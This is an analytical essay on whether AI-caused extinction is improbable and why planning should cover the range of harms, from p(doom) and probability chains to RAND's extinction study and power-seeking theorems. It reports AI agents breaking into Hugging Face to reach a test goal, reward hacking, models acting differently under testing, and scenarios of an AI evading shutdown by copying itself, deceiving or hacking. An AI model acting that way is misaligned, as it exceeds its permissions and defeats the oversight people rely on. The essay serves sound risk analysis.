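# The improbability objection to AI existential risk, and the case for planning across a range of outcomes

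## What is the disagreement about?

Some developers and researchers of artificial intelligence (AI) warn that future systems could cause human extinction. Many critics respond with the improbability objection, which holds that extinction from AI is very unlikely and that policy should focus on other problems. Others reply that extinction may well be improbable, but that AI could still cause many harms worse than today's and short of extinction. They want plans that cover the whole range of outcomes, as climate planners supposedly do.

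The dispute reached a mass audience in September 2026. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a mathematician who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes the thread at length. Coxon accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, through systems that improve themselves. The same night Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems to human intentions, replied that Coxon was right. He estimated the risk at ">10% within the next decade", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Both men were speaking of future systems. Coxon told CNN that current models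 carry no risk of extinction. Hubinger called the risk from them low, according to Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*, and gave his estimate as a personal view, which Anthropic has not adopted.

Critics answered within two days. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry's claims, wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that readers need not worry about that scenario, but that AI was already doing harm and many of its risks were real. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, dismissed the arguments as "sci-fi" in the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, took the danger seriously but complained that Coxon had offered no proof and nothing a regulator could act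 on. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argued that soon only two opinions were being heard, that AI has a good chance of killing everyone or that the warnings are marketing.

Coxon's thread drew more than 100 million views within days, while a very similar resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared the two and warned against treating the size of the audience as evidence. Hearing a claim repeatedly can make it seem plausible, whether or not it is true.

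### Three claims

People on both sides shifted between three claims: that extinction is likely, that it is possible enough to matter, and that AI could cause some kind of very large harm.

International Business Times' *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* reports that Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, puts the chance of extinction within the next decade above 50%. Hubinger's words commit him to a much weaker claim. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 12% expects people to still be here in ten years. Marcus's headline could therefore turn out true without making Hubinger's estimate a bad one, just as a patient's survival doesn't show that the surgeon was wrong to warn of a one-in-ten risk of death.

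Anyone who says extinction is likely enough to matter is making two claims, that its probability has a certain size and that a probability of that size should change what governments and companies do. Hardly anyone disputes the second claim when the probability is 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* notes that almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are sceptical of extinction warnings, grant in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that a 10% chance over a few decades would make the issue a top priority, but they deny that anyone has a sound way of arriving at that figure.

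Many critics agree with the people they criticise that AI could do very large harm. Cal Newport, another computer scientist, finds the Anthropic researchers' rhetoric deranged and doubts that agents (programs that repeatedly ask a language model what to do next and then do it) can become superintelligent on their own. Yet in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he wants companies to stop strengthening unsupervised agents with hacking tools, and suggests that Congress step in. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, fears people who would use AI to oppress and kill others. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two veteran sceptics of environmental doom accept that software can do terrible damage without any will of its own.

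In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement*, Narayanan and Kapoor judge the extinction warnings sincere but wrong. They still credit the people who make them with one correct observation, that societies spend far too little on defence against catastrophes. Their main example is pandemics. A 2019 report put the cost of adequate preparation at one or two dollars per person a year in most countries, and even after COVID governments funded only a fraction of what was needed.

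So a critic can win the argument about whether extinction is likely and leave the question of very large harm untouched.

### Earlier warnings

In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI whose only task is to make paper clips, and which ends up turning the whole Earth into paper clip factories, a story retold in Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end*. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) developed the worry at length and became the standard reference. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning that Bostrom and others have used. It begins with the claim that people find it hard to specify exactly what they want from a machine. Whatever goal the machine ends up with, it will achieve more of it by staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping the goal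 unchanged, so it is likely to resist correction. If it can also improve itself, it may outstrip the people trying to correct it.

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living scientists in the field. The statement did not specify a probability, so people could sign it whether they thought extinction was likely or a remote possibility worth guarding against.

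Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, and Soares make a much stronger but conditional claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write more specifically in *The Problem*, an introduction from MIRI, that extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current understanding and methods. A reader could accept this and still put the chance of extinction within ten years at 1%, on the grounds that nobody will manage to build such a system by then or that governments will stop the attempt.

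### What the words mean

Extinction means that every human dies, so a virus that killed everyone except a few thousand islanders would not count. Existential risk is the risk of either extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss could happen without any deaths. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All* describes one example, which researchers call enfeeblement, where people gradually hand over decisions to machines until they can no longer shape, or even understand, their own future.

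Swoboda and colleagues found that both alarmed authors and critics use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms, and proposed treating existential risk mainly as extinction risk. That would make the debate clearer, but several of the September statements fit only the wider sense. Samuel Marks, a colleague of Hubinger's, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" in a post quoted in LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'*. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, expected that superintelligence without better alignment would bring a permanent loss of control, after which "most people could die", an outcome short of extinction.

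A catastrophe is a very large harm short of extinction, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a country's power grid for a winter and kills a hundred thousand people. It has no agreed minimum size. In an essay written after a Senate hearing in May 2023, Marcus set the threshold at an incident that kills 1% of the population, roughly 80 million people. The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* considered deaths above 10% of the world population, and separately a smaller harm event. The 272 experts in *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* used a threshold of a million deaths or a $100 billion loss, even if nobody died, and gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. A probability of "catastrophe" is therefore of little use unless the forecaster states the threshold.

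Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while working towards a goal in a test. Nobody had wanted them to reach the goal that way. Loss of control goes further, and means that people can no longer correct or stop such a system. For example, operators might order a shutdown after the program has already copied itself to computers they cannot reach. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems cannot cause a loss of control on the scale of humanity. AI could also do great harm without misalignment or loss of control. A perfectly obedient model could help a murderous person design a pathogen, and arguing that machines will never develop aims of their own does not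 lower that risk.

Researchers summarize their views as p(doom), a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term began partly as a joke, and people define doom differently. Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans within ten years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", with no date attached. Because the two estimates cover different outcomes and periods, comparing them doesn't show which man is more worried.

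### How one person can hold both views

A single probability of doom leaves out smaller disasters. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project with separate questions about disasters of different sizes, from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses up to the loss of 10% of humanity. People can observe the smaller disasters and might learn something from them about the larger ones.

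Each answer in such a series is an exceedance probability, the probability that harm is greater than a given size. The chance that a river rises more than three metres this year is another example of an exceedance probability. With enough of them, a forecaster has a severity distribution, a set of probabilities covering every level of harm from negligible to extinction. Here is an invented severity distribution for deaths caused by AI over ten years.

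| Deaths | Chance of at least this many | Chance of ending between this row and the next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 28% |
| 1 million | 12% | 10% |
| 800 million | 2% | 1.5% |
| Everyone | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The figures in the right-hand column come from subtraction and add up to 100%. If the chance of at least a million deaths is 12% and the chance of at least 800 million is 2%, then the chance of a death toll between those sizes is 10%. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the prices on public forecasting questions the same way.

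The person who filled in this table puts the chance of extinction below 1% and the chance of a disaster with a million deaths above 10%. These estimates are consistent. Extinction would also kill more than a million people, so the chance of a million deaths must be at least as high as the chance of extinction, but it can be higher by any amount. Another forecaster might also put extinction at 0.5% but a million deaths at 0.6%. If we know only that two people think extinction is very unlikely, we can't tell whether they agree about anything else.

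Marcus, for example, allowed in a 2023 essay that extinction might be "vanishingly unlikely" but thought the chance of an incident killing 1% of people was "a lot higher".

At the other end, anyone who puts the probability of extinction above 10% must also put the probability of at least a million deaths above 10%. But they could believe that AI will either stay under control or kill everyone, and so give almost no probability to the outcomes in the middle rows.

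### The range argument

The reply to the improbability objection can now take a definite form.

1. Between the harms AI does today and human extinction lie very harmful outcomes that are, taken together, probable enough to matter.
2. The improbability of extinction does not by itself show that those outcomes are improbable.
3. When harm could fall anywhere on a wide range, planners should prepare for the range, giving each part weight for both its probability and its size, as climate planners do.
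4. AI resembles climate change closely enough for this way of planning to work: people can judge the probabilities well enough to use them, and can take measures that reduce the harm.

Conclusion: governments and companies should prepare for the range of AI outcomes, and the improbability of extinction is no reason for them not to.

Premise 1 is a factual claim that people can dispute for opposite reasons. A critic may think AI is too weak to cause disasters of that size, while a forecaster who leaves the middle rows empty may think AI is so dangerous that it would cause something worse.

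Premise 2 is true as a matter of arithmetic. But people have reasons for their low estimates of extinction risk, and some of those reasons also apply to smaller disasters. Someone who doubts extinction because they expect AI systems to remain weak and easy to switch off also has reason to doubt many smaller disasters. Marcus doubts extinction because humans are resourceful and live all over the globe, but that is no reason to doubt a disaster that kills a million people.

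The climate comparison serves a specific purpose in premises 3 and 4, and it is easy to confuse with a looser one. Marcus's essay makes the looser comparison, that people ridiculed early climate warnings, the world waited too long, and it should not do so again. This is a reason to avoid delay, but it does not establish how planners should divide their effort between likely moderate harms and unlikely enormous ones. Someone could accept the whole argument for planning across a range of outcomes and still spend most of the money on preventing extinction, if the size of that loss outweighs its improbability.

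## On what grounds do critics call extinction by AI improbable?

Critics who call extinction by AI improbable most often argue that it requires too many assumptions to hold at once, that nothing could kill every last human, that intelligence would not give a machine the power to try, or that AI systems would have no motive. Only some of these arguments also count against smaller disasters.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) describes such debates as having layers, starting with the first objections people think of, then the standard answers to those, then the objectors' replies, and so on. He admits that his own objections stayed in the bottom layer until recently. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which was never released, and his main argument was that an AI could only want to kill people if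 it had wants. The standard answer is that a machine can pursue a goal without wanting anything in the human sense, as a chess program does when it defends its queen. Gowers remains very unsure how large the risk is. He asks only that people who dismiss it know the answers to their objections and can respond to them.

### The chain of assumptions

For AI to wipe out humanity, several things have to happen. People have to build systems far more capable than today's, the systems have to pursue aims that harm people, attempts to correct them have to fail, and so on. If any of these steps doesn't happen, there is no extinction, at least by that path. A critic can therefore give each of five steps a 50% chance and still arrive at a probability of only about 3% (0.5⁵).

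The answer is very sensitive to the inputs, though. Five steps at 80% each give 33%, about ten times the 3% that five steps at 50% give. Hardly anyone has evidence that could separate a 50% chance from an 80% chance for an event with no precedent.

The multiplication is exact only if each number is the probability of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened. Suppose a critic judges the five steps separately, gives each 50%, and multiplies them to get about 3%. That figure is too low if the steps share a cause. In the extreme case, all five depend on a single unknown fact, so either they all happen or none do, and the chance of the whole chain is 50%. In a milder case, the first step has a 50% chance and each of the other four rises to 90% once the earlier ones have happened, which gives 33%. Such dependence is plausible, because if a company has already released a dangerous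 system, oversight has failed once and may well fail again. But an early, visible failure might also frighten governments into acting, which would make the later steps less likely.

The number of steps to count is also partly a choice. If someone splits a 50% step in two, each half should get about 71%, because 0.71 × 0.71 is roughly 0.5. People who give each half 50% halve the final estimate for no reason. Survival can also be written as a chain. If humanity needs five safeguards to work and each has an 80% chance, its chance of surviving is about 33%.

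A chain covers only one route to extinction, and there may be several. With three independent routes at 3% each, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.97³, or about 91%, so the total risk is about 9%. A paper by Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman, which Gowers discusses, sorts the ways AI might kill everyone into classes and gives example scenarios for each. The classification doesn't assign probabilities, but critics can use it to see which scenarios they still have to answer after rebutting one. Routes often share links, so their risks don't simply add up. If all three routes need superintelligence and nobody ever builds it, all three fail.

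The chain that researchers cite most comes from Joe Carlsmith, who takes the danger seriously. In a 2021 report, he divided the path to an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and put the overall probability at about 5%, which he later raised to about 10%. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates adapted the six steps to a slightly different question, the chance that an out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe at any time after the invention of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do). Bates, whose background is in health economics, surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk about the steps. Of these, 14 called themselves at least marginally expert.

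| Step, given the earlier ones | Average, all respondents | Average, self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use such systems | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately orders the system to do something catastrophic | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The system meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
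| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers roughly everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| All six steps multiplied | 18.7% | 29.6% |

Most of the gap between the two columns comes from the fifth row, on whether people could contain a misbehaving system. The third row shows how much a single chain can leave out. The average respondent saw a 37.5% chance that somebody would order the system to do something catastrophic, but the chain counts that branch as avoiding catastrophe because Bates asked only about systems that get out of control.

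Bates then argued that 18.7% is misleading. He ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together. Over half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The geometric mean of the results, an average that gives very small values much more weight than the ordinary mean does, was 1.6%. The results skew low because one low answer keeps the product low, however high the others are. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% give about 1.3%, even if the sixth is 100%.

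So the median risk, the value with half the worlds on either side, is far below the mean, but the mean gives the overall chance of catastrophe. Suppose someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 31%. In 200 such worlds, 100 of each kind, we would expect 1 + 31 = 32 catastrophes, so the chance of a catastrophe is 16%, the ordinary mean. The geometric mean, 5.6%, doesn't match the number of catastrophes. In Bates's simulation too, the ordinary mean must be close to the 18.7% he started from, because he drew the steps independently. Somebody who accepts his inputs and wants to know how likely the catastrophe is should use that figure, not 1.6%.

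Bates's result is better evidence for a different claim, which he also makes, that most of the danger lies in a minority of possible worlds and that finding out which kind of world this is would be worth a lot of money. He warns that his method fails if the steps are correlated, and that Carlsmith's chain allows for only one dangerous system. If containing the first system doesn't contain the next, the total risk grows with each one, and ten independent systems at 1.6% each give about 15%. Bates doesn't treat even 1.6% as negligible. He writes that he would have to think very hard about donating bone marrow to a stranger if it carried that chance of death.

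Arguing that extinction is improbable because it requires a chain of steps can make smaller disasters look unlikely too, but only if they require the same steps. For example, a terrorist could get help from an obedient model without most of Carlsmith's steps occurring.

### Could anything kill everyone?

Marcus grants, for the sake of argument, that machines are trying to take over, that they are superintelligent, and that nobody can unplug them. He says someone still has to explain how this would kill every human being, and he has never seen a sophisticated explanation. The best attempt he knows is Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but he finds its account of the extinction itself weak. He adds that people who warn of a war between humans and machines seem to know very little about how wars work.

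The AI researcher Toby Walsh ranked five of the usual scenarios from least to most plausible in an article for The Conversation, which The Free Press Journal summarized in the weeks after Coxon's thread. He considered least plausible the claim that a superintelligence would destroy humanity in a way that humans can no more foresee than a dog can foresee a nuclear war. Next came Bostrom's paper clip machine, then an engineered pandemic, then a nuclear war that AI starts by breaking into command systems or feeding false intelligence to commanders. He thought the most plausible scenario was that job losses, misinformation, polarization and artificial companions would slowly wear society down until it could no longer sustain itself. In that scenario, AI speeds up damage that people do to themselves.

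Walsh concedes that the first scenario is the hardest to argue against. Someone playing a chess grandmaster usually can't predict the winning moves but can still be quite sure of losing. In chess, though, everyone knows that the pieces are enough to force a win. The dispute here is over whether the physical world contains a workable way to kill eight billion scattered people, and intelligence can't find a method that doesn't exist. Walsh instead answers that superintelligence still seems some way off. That is a weaker reassurance, since it holds only until the machines improve, and he notes that AI has recently solved one of the hardest known problems in mathematics.

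RAND, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, made the most systematic attempt to settle whether AI could physically kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. They then tried to prove themselves wrong. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would want to. They didn't count the collapse of civilization as success, because they thought a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

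The RAND team examined three routes to extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. The team thought a deliberate attack with a pathogen could come close enough to be a plausible extinction threat, although one that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. Isolated communities would shut themselves off as soon as they understood what was happening, so an attacker would have to find and kill them by other means. On this threat, The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as saying that the team "cannot rule out the possibility". Ordinary climate warming would not kill everyone, even if AI made it worse. Deliberately releasing far more potent greenhouse gases could, and the report calls this a possible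 falsification of the team's hypothesis, but adds that it is unclear what AI would contribute.

The team also judged that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. To cause extinction, an AI would need that aim, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to get human help and hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it had died. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

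Three sceptics set out to show that there is no credible way to kill everyone, but they could rule out only one of the three routes they examined. Their work still helps the critics because it replaces a vague fear with a list of demanding conditions for extinction, though it doesn't provide a probability. The report also notes that an attacker could combine methods, and that a small surviving population might not outlast the next natural catastrophe.

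Walsh is more optimistic about disease than RAND's team. He points out that very transmissible viruses tend to be less lethal, since a pathogen that kills its host quickly has less chance to spread. But that tendency comes from natural selection, and RAND's team was considering an attacker who designs a pathogen on purpose. Walsh himself cites a Stanford experiment in which an AI model designed 16 new viruses.

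The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, replied to RAND in a post titled *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. The post asks why a superintelligence would confine itself to the three methods RAND thought of. It also argues that RAND used the wrong threshold, because conquerors seldom kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI that gained control in that way could later cause extinction by any method, without needing to hurry.

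The Rotterdam example is only partly comparable, since Germany already had an army inside the Netherlands and its threat was credible because everyone could see the bombers. An AI would need some equivalent. Still, taking control would require far fewer deaths than extinction, and a permanent loss of control is also an existential catastrophe. One commenter below the post objected that this changes the question, since RAND had chosen to study only extinction. That is a fair defense of RAND, but it also means that people can't use RAND's study to dismiss existential risk in the wider sense.

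Of the four arguments, this one gives the least reason to think smaller disasters are unlikely. Walsh warns that the remaining nuclear weapons could kill about half of humanity, or four billion people, mostly through famine.

### Intelligence, power and checkpoints

Critics also argue that even if a method of causing extinction exists, intelligence alone is not enough to carry it out. Walsh argues that the paper clip machine would run into planning permission, lawsuits and public anger long before it had converted the planet into paper clips. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues gave the fullest version of this argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* in July 2023. They accept that a superintelligence may be possible and ask how it could cause an extinction.

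The essay argues that intelligence doesn't decide extinctions, disputing the common claim that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, several hundred million years ago, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill three-quarters of all species, many of them surely more intelligent than plants. One species destroys another by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing the environment, and the essay argues that AI can't do any of these. It doesn't compete with people for energy and chips, because people supply them. It can't hunt, and its effect on the climate is up to the people who build the power plants.

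Richards and colleagues conclude that a superintelligence would have good reason to keep people alive, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. It would lose that reason only if machines ran the whole economy, from mines and shipping to chip factories and power stations. Getting there would take a long time, and people could notice the danger and stop at every major step.

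The Devonian example shows that greater intelligence doesn't automatically bring extinction, but it also shows that a large enough change to the conditions other species live in can cause extinction without intelligence or hostility. The point about dependence is also limited. A system that needs people to run its power plants doesn't need all eight billion of them, and it needs those people only until the replacement machines work.

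Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the checkpoint argument premise by premise. They list five moments at which people could intervene: when they decide whether to build a superintelligence, when they give it the resources it needs, when they automate the economy, when they give it access to weapons, and when they see it becoming dangerous and try to switch it off. If people can intervene at each of these moments, the argument goes, they can prevent the catastrophe. The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker put the argument more briefly, writing that the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful, tamperproof computer is not to build one.

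They answer that once a superintelligence exists, the later checkpoints are much weaker than they look, because it would outperform people at persuasion, planning and hacking. It could earn money on financial markets, hire or deceive people, break into networks, and copy itself elsewhere before anyone tried to turn it off. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI wiping them out and switch off the computers. By 2023 he was himself warning of existential risk, mainly from malicious use.

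This answer goes a little too far. If a superintelligence can by definition get past any obstacle, then no fact about the world could count against the danger. The answer also doesn't show whether persuasion or hacking would be enough to take over a world where people have armies and can cut the power. Quite possibly, some obstacles take a lot of time and resources to overcome, however intelligent the system is. But the answer does show that a critic can't rely on the off switch while also granting superintelligence in the full sense.

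Swoboda and colleagues find the earliest checkpoint, before anyone builds a dangerous system, the most promising. It works only if people can recognize such a system in advance and agree not to build it. They doubt that people can do either. New abilities have appeared in AI models without warning, researchers still understand little of what goes on inside them, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause requested in a 2023 open letter.

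Some events in 2026 give the critics some support. At the end of September, OpenAI dropped its plans for a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had become harder to monitor, according to ITPro's *AI risk decoded*. In this case, a company noticed a warning sign and stopped. *AI could possibly end humanity* (Broad and Metz, 2026) reports that companies can still shut off systems that go wrong. It quotes the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who thinks an AI escaping from a laboratory to kill millions is "very far away" and worries much more about an escaped virus.

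However, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July gained access that nobody had granted them. That is a problem for the argument that people hand over access one decision at a time. OpenAI's decision was also voluntary. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no consensus on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or which signs would give the best warning. Developers do most of the testing themselves, with little outside checking, and models may behave differently when tested. Without agreed warning signs, a checkpoint depends on someone making the right decision under commercial pressure.

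Even switching off a rogue AI raises practical questions. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to identify who or what was behind it. Officials can't tell which computers to switch off if they don't know where the agents are running or whether a foreign government sent them.

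Richards and colleagues also relied on robots improving much more slowly than software, an assumption that was reasonable in 2023 but is weaker now. According to a RAND paper on robotics and advanced AI, millions of robots already in use could be one software update away from serving a hostile AI. Such robots could do a lot of harm, but they would still be far from able to run mines, ports and chip factories without people. The essay's central claim, that AI can't yet do without humans, therefore still holds at the end of 2026.

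A machine that depends on people for electricity has reason not to kill all of them. This is a reason to doubt extinction but not smaller disasters, since AI could cause a power grid failure or a financial collapse without having to outlive its maintainers. Richards and colleagues readily accept this. They think that AI could be implicated in the deaths of millions, and that flawed, fairly stupid systems are more likely to be responsible than brilliant ones. They object to making extinction a global priority partly because they fear it would distract from harms like these.

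### Would an AI system seek power?

Most warnings about extinction assume that an advanced AI would try to gain power over people, whatever it was built to do. The usual argument for this is instrumental convergence, Bostrom's point that staying switched on and gathering resources help with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that a weak form of this idea is true but that the warnings depend on a much stronger one.

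The philosopher Thorstad separates three claims. The first is that power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them. The second is that many agents would therefore pursue power. The third, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of agents would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Each claim is harder to establish than the one before. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, very few people who like having money want to rule the world.

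One argument for the third claim starts from misalignment. Training does produce systems with the wrong aims, and the paper gives several examples. A program rewarded for leaving no visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see them. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. But misalignment comes in degrees. A system that gives slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. To be dangerous in the required way, a system must give either far too little weight to human disempowerment or so much weight to something else that it outweighs everything. Thorstad finds no example close to this degree of misalignment, and notes that many of the examples involve very simple programs.

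The other way is mathematical. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain model, most goals favour keeping options open. In the model an agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which carries a reward. They define the power of a state *s* as follows:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × expected value of [V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here R(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, and V\*(*s*) is the most total reward the agent can collect from that state onwards. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. The expected value averages over the rewards the agent might have. Subtracting R(*s*) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit when γ is close to 1. A state therefore has high power if an agent there can expect to do well under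 many different goals.

Most ways of assigning rewards favour avoiding shutdown, because a switched-off agent has only one future. Suppose an agent can end up permanently switched off, in room A, or in room B. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these outcomes in six orders. Being switched off gets the highest reward in two of them, so the agent does better by staying on in the other four. With 99 rooms instead of two, it does better by staying on in 99% of the orders. The theorem generalizes this counting. If one choice leads to a set of options that contains a copy of the options behind another choice, then the first choice is best under at least as many orderings of the rewards as the second.

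Thorstad accepts the proof but makes three objections to what people infer from it. First, the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, which an agent can do without taking over the world. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would gather resources at everyone else's expense, but they offer little support for this. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued that disempowering humanity might even close off options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with.

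He then replaces the single switched-off state with Dreamland, a large closed network of harmless states in which the agent only does things like count sheep. If there are two rooms outside and eight states in Dreamland, the highest reward falls inside Dreamland in eight out of ten orders. By the same counting, most agents would now enter Dreamland and stay there. A defender could accept this, but then engineers would have an easy fix. Or the defender could reply that a clever agent would see Dreamland as just another way of being switched off. In that case the number of states doesn't predict how the agent will behave, which undermines the original result too.

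Finally, an agent acts on the rewards it has, however many other arrangements were possible. Thorstad, for example, would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If the alternatives to helping her are robbery, blackmail and murder, most ways of shuffling his values would favour a crime. This doesn't show how likely he was to become a criminal, because neither a person's upbringing nor an AI's training shuffles values at random.

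These are good objections to the theorem as a forecast, and anyone who raised their estimate of extinction because of it should lower it again. But they don't establish how low the risk is. Thorstad claims that the leading arguments for catastrophic power-seeking fail, which doesn't show that it won't happen. He also asks for evidence that a *wide range* of agents would seek power so drastically, while Carlsmith's argument requires only that *some* misaligned systems do. If companies run millions of agents, even a rare disposition to seek power in this way may be enough.

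Part of his evidence has also become less convincing. To show that language models understand what people mean, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answers in a conversation are weak evidence of how it acts during a long task. A newer model could easily explain why one shouldn't break into a company to do well in a test, yet OpenAI's agents did just that at Hugging Face. The break-in counts against Thorstad's claim that language models are much less prone to exploit badly specified goals. It doesn't undermine his claim that nobody has observed misalignment on the scale that extinction would need, since breaking into one company is far short of disempowering humanity.

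An AI agent could cause a disaster smaller than extinction without seeking power. If it were connected to a hospital network or a power grid, a harmful shortcut it took to finish an ordinary task could kill people.

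## Why do critics aim at the most extreme scenario?

Many arguments that AI is unlikely to cause extinction don't show that smaller disasters are unlikely, and many critics accept this. They still aim most of their criticism at extinction, partly because the people they are answering talk about it, and partly because of their own views about evidence, public attention and company motives.

### What sceptics say on one podcast

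The Lex Fridman podcast, whose interviews typically last two or three hours, has featured prominent people on both sides. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, took 463 transcripts and had language models break each guest's opinions about AI into conclusions and the premises behind them. Two models worked separately, and a third compared and merged their answers. The models also filled in unstated premises that a speaker needed, and labelled each conclusion optimistic, pessimistic or neutral.

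A revised version from September 2026 covers more episodes and compares 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones. It sorts the optimists' reasoning into 38 types of argument under five disputed questions. The counts for these types add up to 101 chains of reasoning, more than the 87 optimistic conclusions, so some conclusions contributed more than one.

| Disputed question | Sceptical chains | Most common sceptical argument |
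|---|---|---|
| Can people engineer an AI's motives and keep control? | 29 | AI didn't evolve, so it has no drive to threaten anyone (6) |
| How quickly could AI become powerful enough? | 21 | There is no credible near-term path to superintelligence (10) |
| Will AI protect humanity or replace it? | 20 | Superintelligence would help to solve other existential threats (6) |
| Is precaution premature? | 19 | Other catastrophic threats are more credible (5) |
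| Is the danger human misuse or AI acting on its own? | 12 | The danger is human misuse (8) |

Half of the chains are about control or the speed of progress, so these sceptics mostly argue that the extinction claim is false. Only four chains include the complaint that fear of doom leads to harmful restrictions or crowds out other concerns. Two chains rest on the claim that nobody can validly assign a probability to AI doom, since it has no precedent and no known mechanism. One speaker attributes the warnings to the status anxiety of men used to being the cleverest person around. Only one chain is a direct argument that exterminating humanity would be extremely hard, and it leaves open the possibility that AI might bring down civilization.

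Truong and colleagues also paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the earliest premise on which each pair disagreed. Of 7,477 pairs, 40% disagreed first about what causes what, 26% about a forecast, and only 11% about a value judgement. In the first version of the study, which had 82 conclusions about existential risk, moral disagreements made up 1%, so the exact shares depend on the sample and the coding. In both versions, though, people seldom disagreed first about what would be good or bad.

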